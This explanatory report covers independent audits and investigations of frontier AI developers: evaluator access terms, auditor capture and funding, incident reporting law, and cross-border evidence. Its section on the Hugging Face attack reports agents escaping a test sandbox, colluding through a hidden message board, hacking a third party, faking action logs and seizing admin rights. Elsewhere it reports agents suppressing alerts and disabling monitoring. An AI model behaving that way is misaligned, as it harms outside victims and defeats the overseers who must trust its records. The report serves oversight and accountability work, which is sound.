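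Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and the other on tests, internal deployment and detectability. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including evidence that supports Apollo's conclusions, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect those conclusions. This helps protect Apollo's right to reach an unwelcome conclusion, but readers may be unable to check it if the supporting evidence is redacted.

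### How the pilot compares with the promises

The AI Evaluator Forum's public letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), published on 18 September, sets out five conditions for credible embedded evaluation. More than 100 people initially signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Many of the signatories run or work for organisations that carry out evaluations, such as Transluce and METR, so they have an interest in generous terms for evaluators.

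| Issue | The Forum's condition | OpenAI in September | The November pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The same systems, data, tools and offices as senior staff who do similar assessments | "Employee-like access" | Material relevant to agreed questions, with grounds for withholding it |
| Interviews | Candid one-on-one conversations with relevant staff | Altman's phrase suggests ordinary contact with staff | For Apollo, staff whom OpenAI selects |
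| Publication | Evaluators control the text; companies get a limited time to redact on narrow grounds | "Editorial independence" | Apollo controls its conclusions, but OpenAI can redact evidence |
| Range of views | Several organisations with different expertise | Multiple assessors | Four organisations |
| Conflicts of interest | No ownership, other significant business or payment that depends on findings | Disclosure of conflicts | Varies with the assessor |

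The Forum also wants evaluators to be able to speak to the company's board without going through management, and to be protected from lawsuits and loss of funding if their findings are unflattering. It would give them full access except to data that belongs to customers and other outsiders. An embedded evaluator might therefore need a separate arrangement to read the conversations in which customers were manipulated.

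The pilot comes closest to the Forum's conditions on the number of assessors and falls furthest short on access. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, Apollo says a truly independent evaluation needs the same access as an employee, including every useful record, even those the developer would prefer to hide. Apollo accepted less but obtained permission to describe the limits publicly, so readers can at least discount its findings accordingly. Apollo calls the pilot an ambitious first step.

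Goodfire's role is hard to call an audit. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use it to improve safety, although Goodfire will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement resembles contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused because it thought it could do more good on its own. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but a company that might receive another offer does not have the kind of independence the Forum had in mind.

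Critics objected to the terms within a day. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to have real permission to talk to employees. None can read Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging service. She argued that interviews help evaluators find their blind spots, and that this is harder when they can interview only employees on an approved list. Access to Slack messages would also let Apollo confirm what an employee had said without asking OpenAI for an attestation.

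Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees whom OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to withdraw quietly. Korbak has a dispute with the company, but he was also the technical contact for outside evaluators in the Hugging Face inquiry and knows better than most people what they needed. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, points out that OpenAI can in many cases approve the individual members of an assessor's team, and that METR's assessment will be narrower than the one METR proposed in October.

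OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and can use an existing process to get official statements about things they have learned informally. The lack of standards is a fair point, since somebody has to try out the arrangements before they can be standardised. But it doesn't explain why the company promised employee-like access in September and then selected whom the assessors could meet. The critics are right that the pilot does not fulfil Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz agrees with them but still welcomes the pilot, because the partners are credible and OpenAI let them in voluntarily.

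### What Anthropic has done

Anthropic's first partner was the consulting company Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. It will test models and their safeguards, and look for behaviour that conflicts with what Anthropic intended. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build this capacity. It also acknowledges that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it.

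Accenture already has a large business built on Anthropic's products. It helps companies adopt Claude and has launched a joint product with Anthropic for managers of software departments. The Forum's first condition rules out evaluators that do other significant commercial business with the developer, and the DSA would restrict such an auditor if the other work concerned the matters under audit. Accenture may know more than a small non-profit about how businesses use Claude, which is useful for assessing deployments. But it could lose consulting work if its report made companies afraid to adopt Claude.

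Anthropic's arrangement with METR is closer to the original promise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its results. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools. Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. It also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and was in early talks with other organisations.

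The right to publish was in dispute at both companies. Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Three days later, Anthropic appeared to have softened its position towards some evaluators.

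Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has previously worked with control their own methods, conclusions and decisions about what to publish. With new firms, it reserves the right to comment on reports and approve them. OpenAI said it sought only to redact confidential information, not to approve full reports, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions. An approval right is much stronger than a redaction right because a company can use it to block a report even if it contains no confidential information.

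A METR report on Anthropic from 5 November shows that a company with redaction rights can still remove important findings. METR analysed internal data over about 11 weeks, interviewed staff, and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic says this work began well before the embedded programme and is separate from it. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR praised its "unprecedented access" but that redactions limited how precisely it could describe the acceleration. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic also redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk.

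Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up. That is a plausible reason to keep the details from the public, but not from a regulator bound to secrecy. Brundage and colleagues propose dividing access in this way, with a summary for the public and the full report for the board, executives and, in some cases, regulators.

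Other technology companies have so far mostly offered support in principle. The Forum's letter links to statements by Elon Musk, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella, among others. Nadella welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a few organisations control oversight, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

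### How much assurance an audit provides

Two audits can reach the same conclusion from very different evidence, so Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state which of the four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) the audit achieved.

| Level | What the conclusion rests on | Assessment in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Considerable reliance on information from the company; conclusions mainly about a particular system | The best current practice, and a baseline for all frontier developers |
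| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a look at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions and broader evidence than AAL-2 | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Evidence strong enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

A company might claim, for example, that none of its internal AI agents has exceeded its permissions since June. At the first level, an auditor might test the agents and read the company's list of incidents. At the second, the auditor might examine the original monitoring records and interview the engineers. Higher levels would require evidence that the records were complete, such as a comparison with separate network records. To rule out deception, the auditor would also have to establish that no agents had run outside the logging system.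 This is the accounting problem described earlier, which still has no proven solution.

The OpenAI pilot has features of both lower levels. Apollo will see much non-public material, but it will examine only a few agreed claims and will depend on OpenAI to provide the right records and people. The pilot could reach AAL-2 for one claim and only AAL-1 for another, so a single label for the whole pilot might mislead.

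Whatever the level, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures instead of just validating the company's. They also want companies to be able to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. Their paper has contributors from METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would gain from a larger market for audits. Its lead author, the former OpenAI policy chief Miles Brundage, founded the institute AVERI to promote such audits (Kahn 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). AVERI's case for audits therefore deserves some caution, but the levels make it harder for an auditor to oversell a shallow examination.

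### Auditors who depend on the company

Capture happens when an auditor begins to serve the interests of the company it examines. It can happen without a bribe, since a company that can choose among auditors can look for a lenient one.

Suppose four competent auditors each have a 30% chance of missing a serious fault. If the company hires one at random, the fault has a 30% chance of escaping. If the company can hear all four preliminary opinions and then hire whichever auditor it likes best, the chance that at least one misses the fault is

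$$1 - (1-0.3)^4 \approx 76\%.$$

This assumes that the auditors make their mistakes independently. If they all tend to miss the same faults, shopping around gains the company less.

Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to prevent companies from shopping for lenient auditors. They also want auditors to disclose financial relationships, and staff to observe cooling-off periods before moving between a developer and an auditor. Apollo Research already excludes anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it. Standard terms alone would not stop a company from choosing an auditor known to be lenient, so a regulator might do better to assign auditors itself.

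Brundage and colleagues recommend a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. The government would approve the non-profit's standards, and the non-profit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. A body like this could repeat a sample of audits to estimate how often auditors are wrong, which is not currently known.

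Evaluators' dependence on AI companies for access may be harder to remove than their dependence on them for money. METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. But in their report on the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood Research acknowledged that fear of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had shaped some judgement calls in drafting and redaction. They stood by their findings, but their admission is the clearest evidence in these cases that an invitation can influence what an evaluator writes. A legal right of access would remove much of that pressure, because the company could no longer decide whether to let evaluators in after the next incident.

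### Too few qualified auditors

Few people can both examine a frontier model's training records and recognise when a test has gone wrong, so developers keep turning to the same organisations. METR is working at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and other developers that want embedded evaluators will also need qualified staff.

Some safeguards make the shortage worse. According to one of Reuters' sources, the developers have discussed barring evaluators from working at more than one company at a time, to protect trade secrets. Under that rule, five developers that each wanted a team of six would need 30 people. Without it, ten people who each served three companies might be enough, if the assessments were shorter. Evaluators who see only one company are also less able to judge what is normal. Cooling-off periods reduce the supply further, because many of the most knowledgeable candidates have just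 left a developer.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations combine their skills in consortia or hire subcontractors, so that a security firm and a group of alignment researchers could audit a company together. They also propose an accreditation programme with different grades and specialities, which would let a newcomer take on simple work before a difficult audit. Legal protection for those who follow good practice could attract more auditors, but it must not leave victims of a negligent audit with no one to sue.

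Money may help only slowly, because training specialists to a standard that other experts trust will probably take longer than hiring them. Anthropic and Accenture's combined minimum of $2 billion over five years comes to $400 million a year, which would pay for 800 specialists at an assumed cost of $500,000 each, many more than the six-person teams now at work. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. Repeatable tests would let a small group of experts design checks that less experienced auditors could run.

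### Who pays

In most of the arrangements that require an audit, the audited company pays the auditor. Anthropic funds Accenture's work directly while saying that long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) is about this contradiction. Anthropic justifies the arrangement by saying that the work is urgent and no better system exists yet. If an auditor earns 80% of its income from one developer and thinks a critical report would raise the chance of losing that client by 25 percentage points, publishing the report has an expected cost of 20% of the auditor's income.

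METR relies on donations instead of fees, and its talks with Anthropic were based on the assumption that METR would use its own money. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has still questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. AI companies have also given METR free access to models and tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. This support probably threatens independence less than a large fee would, but an evaluator could find it difficult to work without it.

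With pooled funding, every developer above a certain size would pay into a common fund that an independent board would use to hire auditors, so no single company could punish an auditor by withholding a fee. Compulsory fees from companies and brokers already fund the PCAOB, although listed companies still hire and pay their own auditors. A common fund would make auditors much more independent only if developers did not control the board and could not reject the auditors it sent.

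Government funding makes auditors financially independent of developers but exposes them to political pressure and budget cuts. Insurers and public buyers can also create demand for audits. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when they buy AI systems for sensitive uses, and to settle whether ordinary insurance policies cover harm from AI. An insurer that has to pay for harm has a reason to want a strict auditor for harms that lead to claims, but less reason to care about manipulation that customers never notice.

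## Investigating a suspected breach

An investigation begins with an alarm, a complaint or a tip, rather than on an agreed date as an audit usually does. Often the system is still running and its host is still deleting old logs. The investigator has to find out what happened, and may have to act before the answer is certain.

### From an alarm to a finding

An investigation of an AI system has six main steps:

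1. Preserve the evidence. The investigator copies logs, prompts and network records to storage that neither the system nor the people under investigation can alter, and stops automatic deletion.
2. Identify the system. This means establishing which weights, instructions, tools, permissions and safeguards were in use at the time.
3. Rebuild the sequence of actions on a single timeline, using records from outside the company where possible.
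4. Interview the staff who saw the alarm, decided what to do about it or built the system. It is best to speak to them separately, before they have compared accounts.
5. Test rival explanations by asking what evidence each would leave behind.
6. State how confident each finding is and which gaps in the evidence could change it.

Suppose an AI customer-service agent sends a company's database to an outside address. The operator may have told it to, someone may have hidden an instruction in a document the agent read, a thief may have used the agent's password, or the agent may have acted without being told to. The system prompt, the document and the login records would help distinguish these explanations. The investigator could also rerun the agent in a sealed copy of its environment. If the agent sends the data in 18 of 20 runs with the document and in none of 20 runs without it, the document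 is very probably the cause.

Stopping the harm can conflict with preserving the evidence. Shutting down a machine may erase its working memory, and locking away a dangerous model prevents anyone from rerunning it.

### How the Hugging Face attack came to light

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work in a sandbox, an environment without free access to the internet, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face. The dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

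| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to an ExploitGym run; on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | After another alert, responders find that an intruder has administrator control of an internal system, take it offline and preserve its storage |
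| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's live systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents to the incident |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

Hugging Face announced the attack four days before OpenAI realised that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI made the connection after finding Hugging Face passwords and access keys among files that the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials because an attacker had taken them. Hugging Face's records also contained the name of an OpenAI server and the storage account that the agents had used. This match between separately kept records is much stronger evidence than either company's logs alone.

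OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. It says the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not realise how significant the agents' message board was. It also says its current monitoring, which reads agents' reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but the larger failure was that OpenAI had an alert two weeks before the break-in, traced it to the right test, and decided to let the test continue.

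A new rule addresses this failure. OpenAI's safety, security and research teams are expected to pause the activity when they receive a severe alert, unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

### What the outside investigators could establish

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research to examine how the agents behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the inquiry's methods unusually openly. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. The seven agreed questions, one of which OpenAI added, covered the models, their instructions, actions and reasoning, any concealment or collaboration, and whether the test itself had contributed.

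Investigators found in the logs that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from each other, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, though the investigators could not rule out a small contribution from other models.

The messages also helped test rival explanations of the attack. The agents had worked out how to generate the test's answers days earlier, which made stealing them a less likely motive. However, they wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the answers. Wijk and colleagues therefore conclude that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

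The investigators' first set of about 285 transcripts came from a search for signs of intrusion. Selecting transcripts this way can make an attack look more widespread than it was, because it leaves out agents that did nothing suspicious. OpenAI later provided a broader set, which brought the total to about 1,300. To check its completeness, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They estimated that the agents in their set had written well over 95% of the relevant messages, but that gaps in the transcripts left them with only a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

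Agents had also faked the recorded result of at least one action in about 7% of the transcripts. Every fake the investigators found was a small, obvious experiment, but they could not rule out subtler ones. Agents had also gained administrator rights over the system that held the messages by 19 July, at least a day before OpenAI copied the messages on 20 July. The investigators think it unlikely that agents had deleted much, since no attempt they saw had succeeded. A copy on a system that the agents couldn't reach would have shown whether any messages were missing.

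The investigators could not read all 1,300 transcripts themselves, because many contained millions of tokens. At an assumed average of two million tokens each, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 130,000 hours, or 65 working years. The investigators therefore used GPT-5.6 Sol, with about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI, and checked what they could by hand.

Relying on AI readers was a serious weakness. They overlooked a large amount of data for an early chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about, and one summary did not make clear that an action was malicious and deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them. Mother Jones reported that one of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the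 readers' reports were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. A future inquiry could estimate how much its AI readers miss by planting known events in some transcripts and counting how many the readers find. It could also use another company's model, if the developer agreed to share the material.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the inquiry. It limited the published report to 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. The investigators state that, apart from the redactions they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers can't check this statement, but it is more informative than an unexplained gap.

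The inquiry's scope was a bigger limitation. It excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the damage, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent another attack. It also excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, which left several possible causes unresolved. An estimated 30–40% of the test's target programs were impossible to exploit in the required way, which gave agents a reason to look for ways to cheat. OpenAI had also trained agents to collaborate in some situations, so they may have treated each other's requests as instructions. Nobody could test these ideas on the main model, because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident, including, it says, for its own researchers.

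The inquiry is therefore good evidence of what the agents did during those days but much weaker evidence of why they did it. METR has called for investigations that trace such behaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's planned fixes would work. These could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A short inquiry could come first, so that other developers learn the basic facts quickly.

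### When the victim does not know

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself, so OpenAI could not have kept the attack secret. A victim that doesn't notice an intrusion depends on the developer to disclose it. In a lawsuit described below, California alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The Australian government reportedly learned only months later that agents had accessed a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

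Late notification of an intrusion harms the investigation as well as the victim's defences. If a victim keeps its access logs for 30 days and hears about the intrusion after 90, it can no longer check the developer's account of events against its own records. It has also missed the period when changing stolen passwords and warning the people affected would have helped most.

### What developers must report

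California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law covers four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
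- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

Catastrophic risks are those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to a bill analysis by the California State Assembly. A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours, according to the law's text, published by CounselStack.

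According to Goyal and colleagues, the Hugging Face attack did not trigger this duty because the definitions centre on death, injury and catastrophic risk outside an evaluation. Some summaries make the law sound broader. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, for example, lists "loss of control" as a reportable incident without mentioning that it must cause death or injury.

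The case comes closest to the fourth category because agents tried to falsify their own records. A regulator might argue that the exception for tests did not apply, since ExploitGym was designed to test hacking, not deception. The regulator would still have to show that the deception revealed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Even a broader definition would help only if it covered near misses. OpenAI announced its role the day after making the connection, well within 15 days. A report about the agents' earlier escapes, in May or June, could have been more useful because it would have come before the attack. But a duty to report every sandbox escape would produce many reports of harmless events.

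The public would learn little from these reports, because SB 53 exempts them from California's public-records law and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027. Members of the public can also report incidents, but only those they know about.

### How to respond before the facts are clear

A regulator with ambiguous evidence can start with a step that does little damage if the suspicion is wrong, and take stronger steps as the evidence grows.

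| Evidence | Proportionate response | Reason to go further |
|---|---|---|
| One unexplained alarm or an anonymous tip | A private question with a short deadline, and an order to keep all records | No answer, or one that the records contradict |
| Several signs that could also have an innocent cause | A demand for particular logs, prompts and interviews | Missing or altered records, or conflicting witnesses |
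| Evidence that points to a breach, or a refusal to provide records | An inspection, with temporary limits on the riskiest tools | A continuing danger |
| Strong evidence of a breach, or weaker evidence of a very serious danger | Suspension of the deployment until an outsider has checked the repair | Proof of a violation, which can justify penalties |

The right moment for suspension depends on the costs of both possible mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that the breach is real, *H* the harm that suspension would prevent if it is, and *C* the cost of suspending an innocent service. Suspension is worthwhile on average if *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means

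$$p > \frac{C}{C+H}.$$

If wrongly suspending a service for a week would cost $1 million, and delaying suspension for a week during a real breach would allow $19 million of harm, the regulator should suspend the service when the probability of a breach is above 5%. If the harm would also be $1 million, the threshold is 50%. If an inspection could settle the question in a day, the regulator should instead compare the cost of a one-day wrongful suspension with the harm from a one-day delay.

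The harm from a false accusation or a delayed response is hard to estimate. A false public accusation can ruin a small company even if the regulator withdraws it, and it may make other companies less willing to report their own problems. Delay can let an agent cause irreparable damage. Keeping early questions confidential reduces the harm from a false accusation, and suspending a single tool or test is less disruptive than shutting down a whole service.

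On 27 June, OpenAI faced an easier choice than most regulators would. The suspicious activity came from an internal test, so a pause would have delayed some research but not interrupted a service for customers. The staff on call did not know what would follow, and most alarms may have been harmless, but even a small chance of a serious escape would have justified a pause.

### California's case against OpenAI

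US states escalated their response over several months. A coalition of state attorneys general demanded answers from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legally binding demand for evidence, at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). California sued the company on 16 November.

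The lawsuit alleges that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about its safety and letting agents enter other organisations' systems. It also alleges that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK points out that these were incidents the company reported, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks.

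The state also alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). If this is true, the three invited researchers, who received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, saw far more than the state did despite its legal powers.

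OpenAI says it has tried extensively and transparently to understand the problem, published both its own findings and independent ones, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified, and that it has engaged constructively with the Attorney General. No court had ruled on the allegations when the state filed the suit.

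California is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, that would be $200,000 per defendant, a trivial sum for OpenAI, though the court could count violations differently. The state also wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and these demands could matter more than the penalties.

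Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the complaint also cites an October report in which OpenAI said it had discovered that internal agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. An investigator who finds no alert therefore has to check whether the monitor was working.

### Whistleblowers and interviews

People can supply evidence that no log contains. An engineer can tell an inspector that a team ran a model on an unlisted cluster, or that a manager dismissed a warning. Such testimony requires no special chips or access to the weights, and it can direct the inspector to the right records. But witnesses forget, misunderstand and hold grudges, so the inspector should treat their statements as leads and look for other evidence to confirm them.

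Employees take a large risk when they report their employer. They need protection against dismissal and against lawsuits for breaking confidentiality agreements, help with legal costs, and a secure way to give documents to a regulator. SB 53 protects employees who report certain serious dangers or violations, but only if their work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Many engineers and contractors who might notice a problem don't do that work. The law also requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel.

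SB 53 offers whistleblowers no reward, whereas the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays them 10–30% of the money it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million. A similar share of small penalties would not persuade many AI researchers to risk their careers, since 30% of a $200,000 penalty is only $60,000. A fixed payment from a public fund might work better. Paying only for information that leads to a confirmed finding would discourage false reports.

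Whistleblowing works best when many people know about a violation. If each person independently has a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 87% with 100 people but only 10% with five. Each person may also be less likely to report in a small group, because small groups are easier to keep loyal and a member who reports is easier to identify. A company that uses AI agents for work that once needed 100 engineers could remove most of the potential witnesses.

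Employees can't report a breach they don't know about, and OpenAI's account gives no sign that anyone there knew of the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. But some staff had seen agents using a message board in May and June, and that information did not reach the leaders who needed it. A routine interview with the people who handled alerts might have revealed it.

Wijk and colleagues spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, which helped them understand the agents' behaviour and how OpenAI had assembled the data. The agreed scope excluded the company's response, so they did not assess the decision of 27 June. In a full investigation, investigators would interview the staff who made that decision, choose the other witnesses themselves, which Apollo did not do in the later pilot, and compare all the answers with the records.

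Employees also watch what happens to colleagues who speak openly. OpenAI dismissed three safety employees in 2026. One of them, Tomek Korbak, has publicly criticised the company's terms for evaluators, which OpenAI defends.

This public disagreement doesn't establish why OpenAI dismissed the three. A company can have a legitimate reason to dismiss someone who has raised concerns, and privacy rules may prevent it from explaining that reason. It can also use a minor rule violation as a pretext. An investigator would compare when the employees raised any concerns with when disciplinary action began, and check whether the company had punished others for the same conduct.

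## Verifying models and their uses across borders

An AI service may depend on companies in several countries, but investigators usually have less power to question staff and demand records outside their own country.

### One service in four countries

Suppose a Chinese company develops a closed model and licenses it to an American cloud company, which runs it in Virginia. A German retailer builds a shopping assistant on the model, and British customers complain that the assistant exploits their money worries.

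| Evidence | Who holds it | Who can most easily compel it | What may stop a foreign authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and records | Developer in China | Chinese authorities | China's Data Security Law |
| Weights in use, serving records, recent conversations | Host in the United States | American courts and agencies | US law on stored communications; trade secrecy |
| System prompt, stock and sales records | Retailer in Germany | German authorities, and British ones because it sells there | Trade secrecy; privacy law |
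| What customers believed and why they bought | Customers in Britain | British authorities | Little, if customers volunteer it |

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law, so the retailer has a strong reason to hand over its system prompt. If the prompt includes an instruction to exploit what customers disclose, the CMA may need little other evidence. Otherwise, the model itself may be causing the behaviour, and the CMA has much less power over the model's host and developer.

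The host may not be allowed to help, because the US Stored Communications Act generally bars American providers from giving the contents of customers' communications to foreign governments. The act makes an exception when the customer consents, so the retailer could agree to release the conversations. An agreement in force since 2022 also lets British authorities demand such content directly, but only in cases of serious crime. A dispute over sales tactics may not qualify.

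Otherwise, Britain has to ask the US government for legal assistance. A review group that President Obama appointed estimated in 2013 that such requests took about ten months on average. A host that deletes conversations after 30 days would by then have nothing to hand over. Members of the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime can ask each other to preserve data quickly, but the convention is meant for criminal investigations, and China is not a member.

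Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can demand data that an American company controls, even if it is stored abroad. An American company hosting a model in Frankfurt could therefore face conflicting duties, because EU data protection law does not accept a foreign court order as sufficient reason in itself to export personal data.

The developer's training records are the hardest to obtain. Chinese law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement bodies without official approval. A developer might therefore be unable to share records that would show its innocence, so its refusal would be weak evidence of guilt. US export rules are another barrier because they can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States.

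Regulators can avoid some of these conflicts by securing evidence in advance. The EU's AI Act requires most foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU, who must keep technical documents ready for regulators. A law could also require operators to keep their own copies of prompts and conversations. An authority that still lacks the evidence can restrict the service in its own market, but without knowing what happened.

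### Models that anyone can copy

Any country can download and test an open-weight model without the developer's permission. In 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models. CAISI is not a neutral judge of a Chinese company, but anyone who doubts its figure for DeepSeek can test the same weights.

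Such a test covers only the version that the developer published. Other questions are harder to answer:

| Question about an open-weight model | Can a verifier find out? |
|---|---|
| Is this file identical to the published one? | Yes, by comparing hashes |
| What can the published model do? | Largely, by testing and retraining it |
| Does a commercial host serve the published version? | Often, with the tests described earlier |
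| How many copies exist, and who runs them? | No, because one download can produce any number of copies |
| Has a private user removed the safeguards? | Only if the copy or its effects come to light |
| Has everyone stopped using a withdrawn version? | No |

A regulator should test both what a model does at release and what others could turn it into. For example, the developer might claim that $100,000 of retraining wouldn't make the model much more useful than a web search to novices doing weapons work. Auditors could test this by spending that amount on retraining the model themselves. But retraining methods improve, so the claim may be true at release and false a year later, and the developer can't recall copies it has already released.

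Tracking chips would not help much, because even a one-terabyte model fits in the memory of a single server with eight Nvidia H200 chips.

For closed models, Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep the weights from leaving a data centre, then monitoring that data centre closely. They reason that a verifier can monitor all use of a model only if it knows where every copy runs. Once a developer publishes the weights, the verifier can't know this and has to look for signs of harm, such as attacks on networks or suspicious orders for DNA. An international agreement on open-weight models would have to apply before release, because a model published in one country becomes available in all the others.

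### Inspection and espionage

A state that signs an agreement with a rival wants proof that the rival is complying, but an inspection detailed enough to catch cheating may also expose the rival's secrets and vulnerabilities. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman call this a trade-off between transparency and security, and argue that it helps explain why arms control is rare.

AI makes this conflict sharper. To test whether a model lacks a dangerous ability, an inspector may need to retrain it, which requires the weights. Unlike a missile inspector, this inspector could leave with a copy of the whole model, since a terabyte fits on a drive smaller than a phone. To check that a cluster isn't launching cyberattacks, an inspector may have to look at the work it does for the country's intelligence services. Even a list of data centres could help an adversary choose targets.

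The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with a similar problem through "managed access", which lets the inspected state cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers before inspectors enter. These measures work when inspectors are looking for chemicals, but in an AI data centre they would hide the evidence inspectors need.

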